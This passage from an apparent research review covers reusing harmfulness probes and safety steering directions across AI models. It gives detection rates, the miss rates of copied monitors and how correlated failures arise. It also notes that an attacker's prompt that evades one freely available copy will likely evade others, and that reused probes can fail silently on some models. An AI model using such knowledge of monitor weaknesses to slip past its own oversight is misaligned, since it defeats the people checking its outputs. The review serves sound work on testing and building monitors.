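For example, suppose two anchors have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a prompt has (1, 1). Its relative representation is (45°, 45°). A second model rotates everything by a quarter turn, which puts the anchors at (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the prompt at (−1, 1), so the angles are the same. But a third model stretches the first axis threefold, which puts the prompt at (3, 1) and changes the angles to about 18° and 72°. The method therefore depends on the angles between prompts and anchors matching across models. They may differ even when two models have identical outputs. Lee and Kondor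 proved that an affine map must link the final-layer activations of such models, but an affine map can stretch axes.

Moving a monitor takes four steps:

1. Run the anchors through the source model.
2. Fit a probe on labelled examples from the source model, using their angles to the anchors.
3. Run the same anchors, without labels, through the new model.
4. Measure each new input's angles to those anchors and apply the frozen probe.

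Bakker and Louizos tested this on six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered prompts from two collections, BeaverTails and Toxic-chat, and the moderation model Llama Guard 3 labelled the exchanges as safe or unsafe. The probes had to predict those labels from the activations. When several source models were available, the researchers could choose the probe that did best on the other source models, without using any labels from the target. Detection in the table is the share of unsafe exchanges caught at a 10% false-positive rate:

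| Probe | BeaverTails AUROC | BeaverTails detection | Toxic-chat AUROC | Toxic-chat detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own, ordinary activations | 0.965 | 86.0% | 0.886 | 68.6% |
| Target's own, angles to anchors | 0.949 | 82.0% | 0.875 | 65.9% |
| Transferred, average source | 0.811 | 55.4% | 0.816 | 47.7% |
| Transferred, chosen source | 0.864 | 63.5% | 0.836 | 53.0% |

The anchors mostly work as intended. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B have the same width and depth, so a probe from one can be applied to the other without anchors, but the average AUROC without them was 0.497, which is about chance. With anchors, Llama's probes scored 0.829 and 0.895 on Mistral.

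With the chosen source, AUROC on BeaverTails fell by less than a tenth compared with the target's own anchored probe, but the share of unsafe exchanges that the monitor missed rose from 18% to 36.5%. These miss rates assume a threshold that gives exactly 10% false positives on the new model, and finding that threshold exactly requires labels from that model. A 10% false positive rate would mean about 100,000 false alarms in a million prompts.

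The reused probes transferred unevenly to other model families. On Toxic-chat, they scored 0.876 for OLMo 3 7B, 0.726 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.669 for GPT-OSS-20B. On BeaverTails, they scored 0.792, 0.630 and 0.575 for the same models, but only 1.0% to 4.8% of these models' answers were unsafe, so each test set of 200 examples contained only about two to ten unsafe answers.

The clearest failure came from a different task, predicting early in a solution whether a model will solve a mathematics problem. Reused probes averaged 0.780 within a pool of four models but only 0.524 on GPT-OSS. A probe fitted on GPT-OSS itself reached 0.787, so the information was decodable and the failure was in reusing the probes. Bakker and Louizos looked for a score that would predict such failures without labels, but neither CKA nor the agreement between the two models' anchor distances did so reliably. A developer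 relying on high similarity scores could therefore have missed the failure.

Anchored probes may also hold up better after model updates. When Bakker and Louizos fine-tuned two Qwen 2.5 models on a few hundred refusal examples, ordinary XSTest probes lost 5 to 10 points of AUROC on a 100-point scale, while anchored probes lost at most about 4. The comparison is biased towards anchoring, because the anchored probe read six layers at once, while the ordinary probes' figure averages six single-layer probes, some of them at early layers.

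The ordinary probes also lost more performance here than on the DeepSeek successors, which had trained on over a thousand times as many examples. The studies probed different layers, but fine-tuning on refusals also targets what a harmfulness probe measures. So the size of an update is a poor guide to whether a monitor still works.

### Learning which layers correspond

Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, fit a map between models but let it work out which layers correspond. For each target layer ℓ, their method first mixes the source layers:

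m_ℓ(x) = α_ℓ₁(x)h₁(x) + α_ℓ₂(x)h₂(x) + …

The weights α are positive, add up to 1 and depend on the input. A small network shared by all layers then converts the mixture into the target's coordinates. In tests on 42 ordered pairs of seven models, the mapped activation was closest to the correct target activation for 81% to 85% of prompts, depending on the models' relative sizes. The figure for the next best method was 69% to 76%. Retrieval got worse when the map used only one source layer per target layer or the same weights for every prompt.

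The improvement mattered much less for monitoring. Sudakov and colleagues took a probe that detects wrong answers to trivia questions in one model and applied it to mapped activations from another. The AUROC was 0.66 to 0.69, only 0.004 to 0.036 above the best alternative. The two models have learned different facts, so a probe fitted to one model's errors may mostly detect questions that are hard for both. The method also requires a separate map for every ordered pair, so twenty models would need 380 maps, whereas the anchor method requires one unlabelled pass per model.

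### Safety steering in image generators

Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, tested the stronger claim of a matched effect. They computed a safety direction in a language model from 1,000 pairs of prompts, each pair describing nearly the same scene in a safe and an unsafe version. They used 27,000 harmless texts to fit a map from the language model to an image generator, then added the mapped direction to the generator's activations as it processed a prompt.

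The map may stretch or shrink the direction, so they reset its length. If v is the source direction and ṽ is its mapped version, the vector they add is

α β ‖v‖ ṽ/‖ṽ‖

where β is the typical length of the target's activations on the harmless texts divided by that of the source's, and α is a strength set by hand. If the target's activations are twice as long and v has length 3, the vector has length 6 at α = 1. Without this correction, steering was weaker and less consistent. The correction doesn't settle the strength, however. In the main comparison, α was 5 for three generators and 3 for Z-Image-Turbo, which is more sensitive.

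The table gives the share of images that either of two automatic detectors judged unsafe, over 4,703 prompts likely to produce such images. The source for the transferred directions was Llama 3.1 8B:

| Direction added | Flux1-Schnell | Flux1-Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7% | 28.6% | 38.4% | 30.4% |
| Random vector | 28.1% | 29.9% | 22.2% | 17.1% |
| Names of the unsafe categories | 14.9% | 17.9% | 40.7% | 28.3% |
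| Generator's own safety direction | 8.5% | 9.6% | 16.3% | 9.1% |
| Transferred by ridge regression | 11.0% | 12.4% | 17.1% | 10.5% |
| Transferred by rotation | 3.8% | 3.5% | 8.7% | 0.2% |

Ridge regression recovers between 80% and 90% of the effect in all four generators, on a scale where the random vector is 0% and the generator's own direction is 100%. This is strong evidence that the direction matters. But the random vector alone removed more than 40% of the unsafe images from Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, so a comparison with the unsteered generator would have overstated the transfer.

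The rotation seems to reduce unsafe images more than even the generator's own direction does, but the comparison also depends on image quality. Poppi and colleagues measured quality with FID, which is higher when a set of images looks less like a reference set. In Z-Image-Turbo, the rotation raised FID from 31.7 to 73.5, compared with 42.1 for the generator's own direction, so some of the unsafe content probably disappeared because the images got worse. In Flux1-Schnell, the advantage looks real because the rotation cut unsafe images to 3.8% with an FID of 34.4, slightly better than the 35.3 of the generator's own direction.

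The transfer from language model to image generator is also less surprising than it sounds, because the direction moved between two representations of text. Poppi and colleagues steered the text encoder, the component that processes the prompt, and in Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo that encoder is itself a Qwen model. It is more surprising that harmless anchors were enough, since film reviews worked so badly for jailbreaking. Some of the anchors came from Wikipedia, whose articles on wars and crimes may have supplied the variation the map needed.

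A reused monitor can also reduce harm without any steering. Lee and Kondor had two models write eight answers to each prompt, then used probes from Qwen 2.5 7B, mapped without target labels, to choose the safest. The share of harmful prompts that received a substantive answer fell from 39.5% to 19.8% in a smaller Qwen model and from 73.8% to 58.4% in Mistral. Of the answers chosen for harmless prompts, 5% to 6% were refusals. This method needs only a fixed readout, so developers can use it even without evidence of a matched effect.

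### Copied monitors and shared failures

The main reason to reuse a monitor is to save time and labelling. Lee and Kondor's probes for toxicity and sentiment, mapped from one model to another, did as well as or better than new probes fitted on 500 labelled examples from the target model. Bakker and Louizos moved a probe for the correct answers to exam questions from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to one with 70 billion. It scored 0.948, compared with 0.960 for a probe fitted on the large model. A developer could do the labour-intensive work on a small model and have a monitor ready when a new model comes out. Reuse also lets an organisation share a monitor without sharing the harmful examples used to build it.

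The case against reuse is that copying a monitor copies its mistakes. If a probe responds to a habit of the people who wrote its fitting data, a prompt without that habit can get past every copy. Suppose two monitors screen the same prompts and each misses a share m of the harmful ones. Both miss the same prompt with probability

m² + ρm(1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With m = 10%, two independent monitors miss 1% of harmful prompts between them, while two perfect copies (ρ = 1) miss 10%, so the second copy adds nothing. At ρ = 0.5, they miss 5.5%. An attacker benefits as well, because a prompt that evades the copy on a freely available model will probably evade the others.

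The size of ρ for transferred monitors is unknown, but Bakker and Louizos's results show how one bad source model can affect many others. Mistral's safety probe had an average AUROC of about 0.94 on Mistral but only 0.66 on the other five models. Testing the probe on Mistral alone would not have revealed this problem, but testing it on other labelled models, as their selection procedure does, could.

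Separately developed monitors aren't fully independent, because developers use many of the same public datasets. Universality could make their errors more correlated. If several models represent harmfulness in the same way, an input that one model represents incorrectly will tend to be represented incorrectly by the others, and a new probe trained on each model would repeat the error. A second monitor is most useful when it fails on different inputs from the first, as might a classifier that reads only the text or a probe trained on examples written by different people.

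On balance, a copied monitor is a reasonable stopgap for a new model that might otherwise have none, but a poor choice as the only safeguard across many models.

### What to test in the new setting

Even for a universal concept, the developer has to set the monitor's threshold on local data. This takes many prompts, but few of them need labels when harm is rare, because almost every alarm on ordinary traffic is false and the share of traffic flagged is close to the false-positive rate. If a monitor flags none of 500 harmless prompts, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.6% (at 95% confidence), or 6,000 false alarms per million harmless prompts. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless prompts with no alarms.

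The detection rate is harder to measure because it requires known harmful examples. A monitor that catches 45 out of 50 has an estimated detection rate of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. The examples should cover the languages and kinds of request the new model will receive, since results from English may not hold in a language such as Bashkir. They also need harmless counterparts that sound harmful, because the XSTest probes raised most of their false alarms on such requests.

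Lee and Kondor offer a partial check that needs no target labels: they test whether a transferred probe's direction lies within the span of a bank of tested probes. With the full bank of 11 probes, 5 of 21 concepts failed this check even though their probes transferred well to all three target models. Rejecting every probe that failed would have discarded some working monitors. Lee and Kondor recommend further validation before deploying a transferred monitor.

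Developers should repeat these tests after every update, including small ones that affect refusals. For a steering intervention, they also have to measure its effect on harmless requests at several strengths. The tests should include legitimate requests close to the unsafe category, such as requests for medical or historical images when a generator is steered away from nudity and gore, because an average over ordinary captions could hide damage to those requests.
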